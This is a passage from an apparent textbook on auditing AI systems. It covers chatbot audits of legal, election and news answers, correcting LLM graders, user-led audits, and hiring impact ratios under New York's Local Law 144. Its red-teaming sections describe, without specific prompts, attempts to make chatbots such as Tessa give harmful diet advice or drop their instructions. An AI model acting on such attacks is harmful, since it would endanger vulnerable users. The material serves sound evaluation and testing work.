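Supporters of looser rules say that many people cannot afford a lawyer and would often get no help at all without a chatbot. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases and found that the share brought by people representing themselves rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise, concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents.

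It is less clear that these people are better off. Cohen-Sasson used features of the writing to identify complaints that AI had probably helped to draft. Courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says that people without a lawyer still very rarely win. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interprets Shah and Levy's data more hopefully, as a hint that AI may be helping people reach court and perhaps win.

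These data cannot show whether AI helped or hurt. People with weaker claims may be more likely to use a chatbot, and some people whose cases failed might never have sued without one. As with Tessa and the helpline, the fair comparison is with what people would have had instead. Researchers could randomly offer a chatbot to some people with similar disputes and track the outcomes for everyone. Escher and colleagues are right that nobody should assume chatbots are better than nothing, but their audit does not show that chatbots are worse than nothing.

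### Election rules

Voting rules are easier to turn into an answer key because officials publish them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), tested six models on elections in ten US states. The researchers consulted current and former election officials and wrote 15 ordinary questions for each state, on subjects such as registration and voting by mail. Another five questions per state contained false or misleading claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 replies.

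For the ordinary questions, the researchers first compiled full answers from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and expected changes in the law. A language model then looked for possible faults in each reply, and seven analysts decided the scores.

In English, 71% of the replies were accurate and complete. About 16% were incomplete, 6% out of date and 6% wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, mostly because more replies left out details a voter would need. GPT-5.5 did best, at 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, while Muse Spark fell from 61% in English to 38% in Spanish.

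The report says that 12% of the English replies could seriously mislead a voter, counting only the outdated and wrong ones. But its scoring guide defines an incomplete reply as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. With those included, 29% of the English replies could cause someone to lose their vote.

Because the researchers asked each question only once, small differences between models may be due to chance. In English, GPT-5.5 fully answered only eight more of the 150 questions than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers also chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, so the error rates may be higher than they would be for the country as a whole.

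### Breaking news

The right answers to news questions change daily, so *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used new questions each day for two weeks in February 2026. A language model read each day's articles from six BBC services in different languages and wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service, 2,100 in all. Six chatbots with web search answered them.

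The chatbots were right 88.1% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 95.6%, though it had also written the questions, which may have given it a small advantage. Accuracy was about 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages. The chatbots wrote good Hindi but often failed to find the Hindi article and relied on English sources that gave different details. The test may have exaggerated the gap between Hindi and the other languages, since the researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, where searches may favour English pages. BBC Hindi also published more local stories, and the chatbots were less accurate on local stories in every language.

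Each question came with five possible answers, which a real user would not supply. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without these options. Across 850 pairs of replies, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 70–71% without them.

Lucky guesses explain only part of this. Suppose a chatbot knows the answer 71% of the time and otherwise picks one of the five options at random. It would score

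0.71 + (0.29 × 0.2) = 0.768, or about 77%

The remaining ten points probably came from the options, which let a chatbot rule out unlikely answers or search for a specific figure. The models' ranking stayed the same, so the multiple-choice scores were still useful for comparing them but overstated how often a user would get a correct answer.

The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a small mistake. On four days, Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in some of the English questions, for instance by attributing a statistic to the wrong organisation. Four models that had scored 88–96% on normal questions scored 19–70% on the altered ones. In the election audit, by contrast, no model endorsed the false claims more than 4% of the time. Most of those claims were familiar, such as rumours about voting machines, and many sources have already debunked them. A user's mistake about yesterday's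 news is probably harder to catch because no one has corrected it yet.

### When the answer key is wrong

One question in the news test was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who come from India. The BBC's Hindi article said 7%, while English maritime reports said 10–12%. A chatbot that gave the higher figure lost the point, although it had reported its source correctly. The test therefore measured whether chatbots could find what a particular article reported, which is not always the same as whether their answers were true.

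Suzgun and colleagues corrected four faulty answers in the key but left some debatable ones. In one, the article said "less than C$5m" and the option marked correct said C$5m. An auditor can reduce such problems by having several people check the key and by accepting more than one answer where good sources disagree. Election answers also need an expiry date, because a court ruling can make a correct answer wrong. The election audit's key describes the rules as they stood in June 2026.

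### Checking an automatic grader

Escher and colleagues estimated that labelling all their replies by hand would take almost 31 weeks of full-time work. To check the language model that did it for them, two of the researchers separately labelled 102 replies. They agreed with each other on 91, or 89%. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement expected by chance, which was about 51% here:

κ = (0.89 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.78

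A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The model agreed with the two researchers less than they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.62 for one and 0.59 for the other.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that even a fairly good grader can distort the results. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones. It would overstate the accuracy of a chatbot that is right half the time, scoring it 60%, and understate the accuracy of one that is right 95% of the time, scoring it 87%.

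If experts label a sample, the auditor can estimate the grader's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails), and then correct the score:

true share = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the weaker chatbot, this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50. In an example with the same grader, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 expert labels for a margin of error of about five points either way.

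The same formula shows how uncertain the 58.4% figure is. Escher and colleagues report that their grader had an F1 score of 0.84 on the replies where the two researchers agreed. F1 combines missed violations and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. If about 60% of those replies were violations, a grader could reach 0.84 by catching 95% of violations and wrongly flagging 30% of permitted replies, or by catching 80% and wrongly flagging 10%. The true rate of unauthorised practice would be about 44% in the first case and about 69% in the second.

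Comparisons between models are even riskier, because a grader may be more lenient with one model's style. Suppose chatbot A is right 80% of the time and chatbot B 75%. The grader passes 90% of the right answers from both, but only 10% of A's wrong answers and 50% of B's. A then scores 74% and B 80%, and applying the same correction to both scores leaves B ahead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing a correction between models can reverse a comparison while making the result look certain. An auditor who wants to rank models needs expert labels for each one. The 102 replies in the legal audit would amount to four or five per model.

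*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough check. Two people labelled 300 replies without knowing which chatbot had written them or how the grader had labelled them, and a third settled disagreements. The grader's labels matched the human labels 96.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. Because the grader came from OpenAI, whose chatbot was among those tested, a model from another company relabelled 250 of that chatbot's replies and agreed on 97.2%. This grader's task was easier, though, because it only had to label whether a reply answered the question.

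Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to grade the free-text answers in the news test. All three agreed on 95% of the replies, but no human checked them, and graders that agree may be making the same mistakes.

### The tested system and the one people use

All three audits relied mainly on programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model. A company's own app may add hidden instructions, filters and other features. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the company's app, five times each. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and answers were slightly more consistent.

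The route could also change which model scored higher. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3 through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). The researchers tried to imitate the apps by adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions, but this barely reduced the gap in accuracy. They could not confirm that the app and the API always used the same underlying model, so some of the gap may have come from a difference in models.

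Cantor and colleagues found a larger gap between the API and the apps on questions about suicide. Chatbots answered directly 77.4% of the time through the API and 62.2% in the apps. For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the rates were 24.8% and 4.6%. But Gemini answered directly more often in its app, so an auditor cannot estimate app results by subtracting a fixed amount from API results.

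Escher and colleagues argue that unsafe replies through the API show that a company has not built enough protection into the model itself. That matters for anyone using a product built on the API. But they acknowledge that their results cannot show how often users of the companies' own apps receive such replies. In the election audit, the researchers had to test Muse Spark by hand in Meta's app because Meta offered no similar API, so Muse Spark's low scores cannot be directly compared with the others.

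The questions can also be unrealistic. The legal researchers based theirs on real disputes but wrote the wording themselves, and a frightened tenant or immigrant might leave out many of the facts. Their follow-up messages were fixed in advance and couldn't supply missing facts when a chatbot asked for them, so the researchers could see whether chatbots asked, but not whether the answers would have improved their advice. The election and news audits had no follow-up messages at all. An auditor could have a person play the user from a fact sheet and answer whatever the chatbot asks, though the conversations would be harder to compare.

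A chatbot's answers may also depend on what it remembers about the user. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini ask test questions in their own accounts. They found that this personalisation could change the answers substantially. An auditor who always starts with an empty account sees only the answers a new user would get.

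Finally, results go out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, reports that the same API endpoint behaved in opposite ways in tests two months apart. Escher and colleagues could still test models from 2023 because the open-weight ones remain available to download, but companies sometimes retire commercial models within months. An auditor of a commercial product should therefore save every reply and repeat the test after each update. Keeping some questions private also helps, because developers may train later models on published ones.

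## Tests by users, affected people and red teams

A question set can only catch mistakes that its authors thought to ask about. The attorneys who reviewed the legal chatbots' advice found faults that the scoring rules had missed, but only in situations that the researchers had written. Auditors can look for failures they didn't foresee by learning from people who use the system every day, giving affected people tools to test it, or recruiting a red team to try to break it. These methods work well for showing that a harm can happen, but they give poor estimates of how often it does.

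### Users who notice a problem

Shen and colleagues call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when ordinary users notice harmful behaviour and investigate it themselves. They collected 15 cases and studied four closely, including a problem with Twitter's photo cropping that the company's own tests had missed. They divide such audits into four stages, though many never reach the last.

1. **Initiation.** In September 2020, the researcher Colin Madland posted a screenshot of a Zoom call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview of the picture showed only Madland, who is white.
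2. **Raising awareness.** Madland posted about the cropping too, and thousands of people joined the discussion.
3. **Hypothesising and testing.** Madland swapped the two people's positions, and the preview still showed the white face. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Perhaps the algorithm liked McConnell's red tie, so the user swapped the ties, but McConnell still appeared. Others tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.
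4. **Remediation.** Twitter promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control.

By swapping the positions and the ties, users in effect ran a paired test without an auditor's help. But they chose which pictures to try, and striking results were more likely to spread than dull ones. Their posts gave Twitter good reason to investigate, but could not establish how often Twitter cropped out Black people.

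How much attention a problem gets is also a poor guide to how serious it is. In January 2019, a user noticed the same algorithm cropping out the heads of two women but not those of the two men beside them. Few people joined in, although the users who started the two audits had similarly large followings. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement made people more alert to racial bias in 2020, but they leave the question open.

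Two of their other cases show which claims users can prove. Guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything on Booking.com found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10, which anyone could confirm by filling in the form. The fault got little publicity, but the site later lowered the minimum to 1. Small-business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. Their accusation got far more publicity, but their lawsuits failed. To prove the claim, they would have had to compare many advertisers with similar businesses that did not advertise.

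A single example can be enough to justify action. Tessa's diet advice would have been a reason to act even if only one visitor had received it. But a tenant who gets a poor answer from the housing association's chatbot cannot tell whether other tenants get better ones, so a complaint about unequal treatment needs a systematic comparison.

### Predicting one person's judgement from 20 ratings

Few users have time to make such comparisons by hand. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) present IndieLabel, a tool that automates much of the process. They tested it on Perspective API, software that publishers such as The New York Times use to detect toxic comments. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps.

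1. The user rates about 20 comments from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the border between toxic and acceptable.
2. In about 30 seconds, the tool builds a model that predicts how this user would rate a much larger set of comments. It uses collaborative filtering, the technique by which a film website predicts what someone will like from the tastes of similar viewers. Here the similar people are those whose individual ratings were in the filter's training data.
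3. The user picks a topic, such as comments containing a particular insult. A chart shows where the filter agrees with the user's predicted ratings and where it does not.
4. The user reads the comments in dispute, selects examples and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The tool uses the user's judgement as the standard and looks for comments where the filter disagrees with it. It predicts that judgement so that the user doesn't have to label thousands of comments. A prediction can be wrong, so an apparent mistake by the filter may be the tool's mistake about the user. In the last step, the user can catch these errors by checking the actual comments before reporting them.

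Seventeen people without technical training tried IndieLabel. They found problems that expert audits had already reported, along with some that had received little attention. The filter they tested missed veiled hate and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Participants also disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others thought it was never acceptable. A developer cannot satisfy both groups with one setting, but can choose between them deliberately.

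Users can run such an audit without the developer's consent if someone else hosts the tool and finds a suitable set of comments. The audit would be harder to adapt to the housing chatbot, because many different tenants would first have to rate a large collection of its replies.

### Red teaming

Everyday auditing usually starts after a system has harmed or offended someone, but a red team can look for failures before launch. According to the 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), red teams often work with the developer. An outside auditor can work without the developer's help, but may then have to use the public interface.

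ORCAA's article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, which proposed red teaming for Tessa, recommends a team with varied expertise, including everyone from developers to end users. Some members might enter nonsense characters that can disrupt a model, while others try to trick it in ordinary language. Other language models can also suggest attacks. For Tessa, a psychologist who treats eating disorders would know how a patient might disguise a request for diet tips, and a developer would know how to make the chatbot stop following its instructions.

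NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gave its red teamers a form that shows what to record. After each task, they reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort these took, and whether it was obvious when an attack succeeded. They also described their strategy, any changes to it, and any harmful results outside the assigned task. The question about harmful results matters most for finding unexpected problems. An auditor should also save the full conversations, because testers may count attacks differently, some by message and others by conversation.

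### Why the success rate is not the failure rate

Red teamers choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble, so the share of their attacks that succeed does not show how often the system fails in ordinary use. That depends on what people really ask:

failure rate = sum over all kinds of conversation of (how common the kind is × how often the system fails in it)

Suppose Tessa gives harmful advice in half of the conversations in which someone asks for a calorie target, and never otherwise. A red team that makes 100 attempts and asks for a calorie target in 80 of them would get harmful advice about 40 times. That result would be the same whether 2% or 20% of real visitors ask for a calorie target, but Tessa would fail in 1% of ordinary conversations in the first case and 10% in the second.

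A red team's success rate can also understate how often a system fails in ordinary use. A team that tries only elaborate tricks might never succeed, even though the system fails half the time on a visitor's plain question. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, therefore emphasises harms that are likely to occur in the real world.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

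NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme combines red teaming with model testing, in which evaluators send the system a fixed list of prompts, and field testing, in which people use it for an ordinary task. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to the NIST report *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues.

Each of the three tasks stood in for a more serious risk. A TV guide that should not reveal plot twists represented systems that must protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner that should respect dietary needs represented risks of personalisation, such as bias. A travel planner represented systems that confidently state falsehoods. NIST counted a violation if an application gave out forbidden content or withheld something harmless.

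Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and NIST combined their labels with the testers' own answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It gives these examples:

| Test | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. But the test that gave the worst score differed from column to column. The meal planner did worse on a fixed list of eight prompts than against people trying to break it. One of the eight prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", so a fixed list does not necessarily represent typical use.

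The overall score in each example equals the worst of the three. This is a cautious way to flag problems, but the score can't be used to estimate how often users would encounter them. The scores also have no margins of error, which NIST plans to develop.

Annotators could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules. Of their 741 judgements, 185 were yes, 445 were no and 111 were undecided. Their assessments could also differ from those of field testers. The testers' answers gave the TV guide a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, while the annotators' labels gave it 3.26 for breaking its rules. The two scores could both be right, because withholding harmless information also broke the rules.

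*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited the pilot's red team. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join online, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second event, at a security conference in October 2024. Choosing the best attackers is a sensible way to find more failures, but it makes the success rate even less typical of ordinary users. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that participants found 139 new ways to break the systems and that the results were never made public. This count shows that the systems had many weaknesses, but not how many people would encounter them.

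ARIA's field tests come closer to measuring frequency. NIST designed them to show how often, and for whom, an interaction has good or bad effects. Testers also said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, which indicates whether a bad answer might lead to harm. But they were doing assigned tasks, and the pilot was much smaller than the full evaluation NIST had planned. It is also unclear whether an application that avoids revealing plot twists would protect medical records equally well. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme is not designed for oversight or certification. In September 2026, the agency published a manual on planning such evaluations, which an auditor could adapt to the real task and users.

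### Members of the public as auditors

Governments use AI to allocate housing, detect fraud and monitor students, and the people affected often have no choice about it. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied whether members of the public could identify the risks. They recruited 110 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed each of them up to three of 13 written scenarios. One described an algorithm that a city uses to prioritise applicants for public housing. Participants rated how risky a mistake would be and chose from a list the groups it might harm.

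In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers had expected. This is easy to achieve, because someone who ticks many boxes will probably get one right. On average, participants identified about 52% of the expected groups. They usually recognised risks related to race or national origin, but often missed those related to gender, age and especially being a parent, which they identified only 29% of the time.

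An auditor can reduce such gaps by asking more people. If each person has a 29% chance of thinking of parents, the chance that ten people all miss them is

0.71¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or 3%

This assumes that people miss things independently. Ten people with similar lives would be more likely to miss the same things, so a varied group is better than one that is merely large.

The study's scoring does not suit a method meant to find the unexpected. The researchers wrote the list of right answers themselves. When participants named veterans or transgender people in scenarios where the list did not include them, the researchers counted those answers as false positives. Some may have been mistakes, but others may have identified risks the researchers had overlooked.

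Participants' risk ratings rose by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each step up in the researchers' severity ratings. Jackson and colleagues conclude that community audits are feasible and valuable. However, nobody in the study tested a working system, and participants may have had no personal stake in the decisions. They had also seen a worked example about a social worker concerned about housing and jobs, which may have steered them towards questions of inequality. The results are better evidence that the public can help draw up an Ethical Matrix than that it can carry out the tests.

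### Twelve people and three sources of health advice

In *CARE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) watched the screens of twelve participants as each researched one question about reproductive health, such as whether birth control causes depression. Participants spent up to ten minutes each with ChatGPT, Google Search and Layla's Got You, a chatbot that gives prewritten answers. The researchers also interviewed them about what they had learned and whether they could act on it.

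The same feature often helped one person and hindered another. Google's list of sources let people choose whom to trust, but some found it too much to read. One participant trusted Layla's Got You because it recommended talking to a doctor. Another said someone with an urgent question during sex would ignore that advice and go to a different site. A non-binary participant looked for organisations that openly supported people like them. An average satisfaction score would hide these differences.

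Only three people researched each question, so the study is too small to explain the differences between participants, which may be due to the questions. Zhong and colleagues say that the same ChatGPT response made some people trust it and others check its sources, depending on their experience with AI. But the responses were not the same, because the sceptical participant had asked for statistics and received links, while one of the trusting participants described an answer without a request for sources. The researchers did not follow up to see what anyone did with the advice.

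The interviews are most useful to an auditor as a source of things to test. The housing association could learn from a few tenants that "contact the office" is useless advice at midnight, then check how often its chatbot gives that advice to people with an emergency.

### Who takes part, and what it costs them

People who volunteer to test a system may have more free time, more technical skill or more reason to be angry than its other users. These differences matter a great deal when an audit estimates an error rate. They matter less when the aim is to find failures, since an unusual user may notice something that others miss. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 people in which LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A toxicity filter's measured error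 rate therefore depends on who rates the comments.

For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing. The interviewees struggled to find and reward participants with the relevant experience, and to guide them without passing on the company's own blind spots. They also warned about majority votes, which can hide a harm even when the testers are a representative group. If a filter harms a group that makes up 10% of the testers, and only that group notices, the vote will be 90 to 10 that nothing is wrong. An auditor should therefore report each group's findings separately.

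The people best placed to recognise a harm may also suffer most from looking for it. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could relapse while trying to make the chatbot Tessa give diet advice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that being exposed to harmful content and having to think like an attacker can cause psychological harm. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of 25 social media users, describes reporting a post as voluntary labour that requires people to fit their concern into the platform's categories and may put their privacy at risk.

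Auditors can pay participants, let them stop at any time and ask less of them. Giving 20 ratings in IndieLabel, for example, is much less work than reading thousands of comments. For Tessa, people with eating disorders could help decide what counts as dangerous, while practitioners or software send the prompts. Shen and colleagues suggest rewarding people who report bias, as companies do for reports of security flaws, but warn that payment could weaken people's motivation to take part. Twitter tried such a scheme in 2021, and participants built on what ordinary users had already found about its cropping algorithm.

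### When to stop, and what to count next

Unlike a set of test questions, red teaming has no clear end point, because a team can always try another attack. ORCAA's article acknowledges that there is no standard for how much red teaming is enough, that results depend on the team's creativity, and that a team will not test for risks it has not imagined. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* adds that researchers do not agree on how to judge an exercise, so a company could run one mainly for show.

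An auditor can at least decide in advance how much effort each red cell deserves, and continue until several sessions in a row reveal no new kind of failure. Two teams working separately can also give a rough idea of what remains. If one finds 20 kinds of failure, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 failures, so about five would remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that all failures are equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

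ORCAA recommends combining red teaming with other tests and continuous monitoring. Shen and colleagues similarly propose that ordinary users search for problems first and experts then investigate what they find. Kennedy and colleagues report that a red-teaming exercise in Singapore, covering nine countries and languages, produced data for new benchmarks. Auditors can turn a failure that one person discovers into a test they run on every later version.

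To find out how often a failure happens, the auditor needs a sample of ordinary conversations, including those in which nothing went wrong. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system for collecting them without the developer's help. Members of a community share their everyday conversations with language models, along with what they wanted and whether they think they got it. Unlike a red team's log or a collection of complaints, these records include the successes needed to calculate a failure rate. But members still choose whether to take part, and they may not notice when an answer is wrong.

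## Comparing selection rates in hiring

An employer's recruitment software usually stores every application, whether or not the applicant advanced. An auditor who obtains these records can compare how often applicants from different groups advanced. The comparison uses only the outcomes of real decisions, so the auditor doesn't need access to the model.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

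The simplest comparison is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and screening software advances 60 of the women and 80 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so

impact ratio = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

US federal agencies apply the four-fifths rule to this number. Under their guidelines, quoted by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages one group. The employer in this example would have needed to advance four more women to reach 0.8.

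The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". Neither a low ratio nor a high one settles whether an employer complied with the law. The ratio also does not show what caused a gap. Real men and women who apply for a job may differ in experience, whereas experiments with matched résumés keep applicants' qualifications equal.

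A tool that rejects few people can pass the four-fifths rule despite a large disparity in rejection rates. If it advances 99% of men and 82% of women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold, but it rejects women at 18 times the rate of men.

### How much the ratio can vary by chance

The 95% confidence interval for the first example depends on the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

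√(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/80 − 1/200) ≈ 0.138

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.271. The interval runs from 0.75 / e^0.271 to 0.75 × e^0.271, or from 0.57 to 0.98. The table shows how the interval changes with the number of applicants.

| Women advancing | Men advancing | Impact ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.32–1.77 |
| 60 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.75 | 0.57–0.98 |
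| 600 of 2,000 | 800 of 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.82 |

The smallest employer would pass the four-fifths rule if it advanced just one more woman. Even with 4,000 applicants, the interval still includes 0.8.

Large employers can pass the four-fifths rule with a gap that is clearly not due to chance. If 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,600 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio of the two rates is 0.9, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but 400 more women would have advanced at the men's rate. An auditor should therefore report the number of people and the confidence interval along with the ratio.

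### Combining several employers' data

Auditors can reduce the uncertainty by combining records from several employers that use the same software, but this can hide what happens at one of them. Suppose employer A has the numbers from the first example, and employer B is larger and advances half of each group.

| Employer | Women advancing | Men advancing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.75 |
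| B | 400 of 800 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Combined | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.96 |

Employer A could publish the combined ratio of 0.96 and appear to treat men and women almost equally.

Pooling data from two employers can also create a gap that exists at neither one. Suppose one employer has 300 female and 100 male applicants and advances 10% of each group, while another has 100 female and 300 male applicants and advances 50% of each. In the combined data, 80 of 400 women and 160 of 400 men advance, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5.

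### New York City's law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* made the impact ratio a legal requirement. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city has three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary on its website, including each group's size, selection rate and impact ratio.
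- The employer must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. It must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but doesn't have to provide one.

The law applies to software that uses techniques such as machine learning to score, classify or recommend people. But under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

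The auditor compares the sexes, then racial and ethnic groups, then combinations such as Black women and Asian men. Some of these groups are tiny. In a sample table in the rules, the software selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do. They must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate. This avoids publishing unreliable numbers, but it can leave the smallest minorities without a ratio year after year.

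For tools that score applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers choose their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 40 people, of whom 30 are men and 10 are women. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 1.0, but the ratio for interviews would be 0.33.

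Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. The records can come from several employers, even ones hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on an audit of pooled records only if it contributed its own, but the rules set no minimum share. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city has not defined "statistically significant" or set standards for test data. It forbids auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex from other information.

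### What the law leaves out

The required calculations do not cover age or disability, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 and still get perfect ratios for sex and race. Gerchick and colleagues cite a finding by Groves and colleagues that industry lobbying helped keep the law's list of protected characteristics short.

The auditor also doesn't have to check validity, which is whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Like a paired test, the impact ratio doesn't show whether the tool can distinguish good applicants from bad ones.

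The audit also leaves out people who never applied. The city's guidance says the law does not apply when software searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. If software invites 900 men and 100 women, all of them apply, and a fifth of each group advances, the ratio of their selection rates is 1.0. The audit would not show that the software invited far fewer women.

The law requires an audit but sets no passing score. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

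### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Suppose two companies use the same scoring software. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, and interviews and references 30% each, so the law applies. The second gives the score 30%, and interviews and references 35% each, so it needs no audit. An applicant cannot see the difference. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

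Some employers may not use these tools, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some to avoid them. Others may have posted an audit where the students did not find it, or sent notices by email. But some may have commissioned an audit and hidden the results, which would violate the law if they were using the tool.

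Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.8 might help someone bring a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost much more than that. Published audits may therefore look better than the ones employers keep private.

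### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for published audits for about 18 months and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Not all of that software falls under the law, so the gap does not measure violations.

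In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This seems to conflict with *Null Compliance*, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, but an audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below it is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56, or 56%

This calculation treats the ratios as independent, which they are not, but it shows that the two findings are compatible. It also shows why one low ratio in a long table is weak evidence of discrimination, especially if the group is small. All the low ratios in the Gerchick study came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The other sets had no clear pattern.

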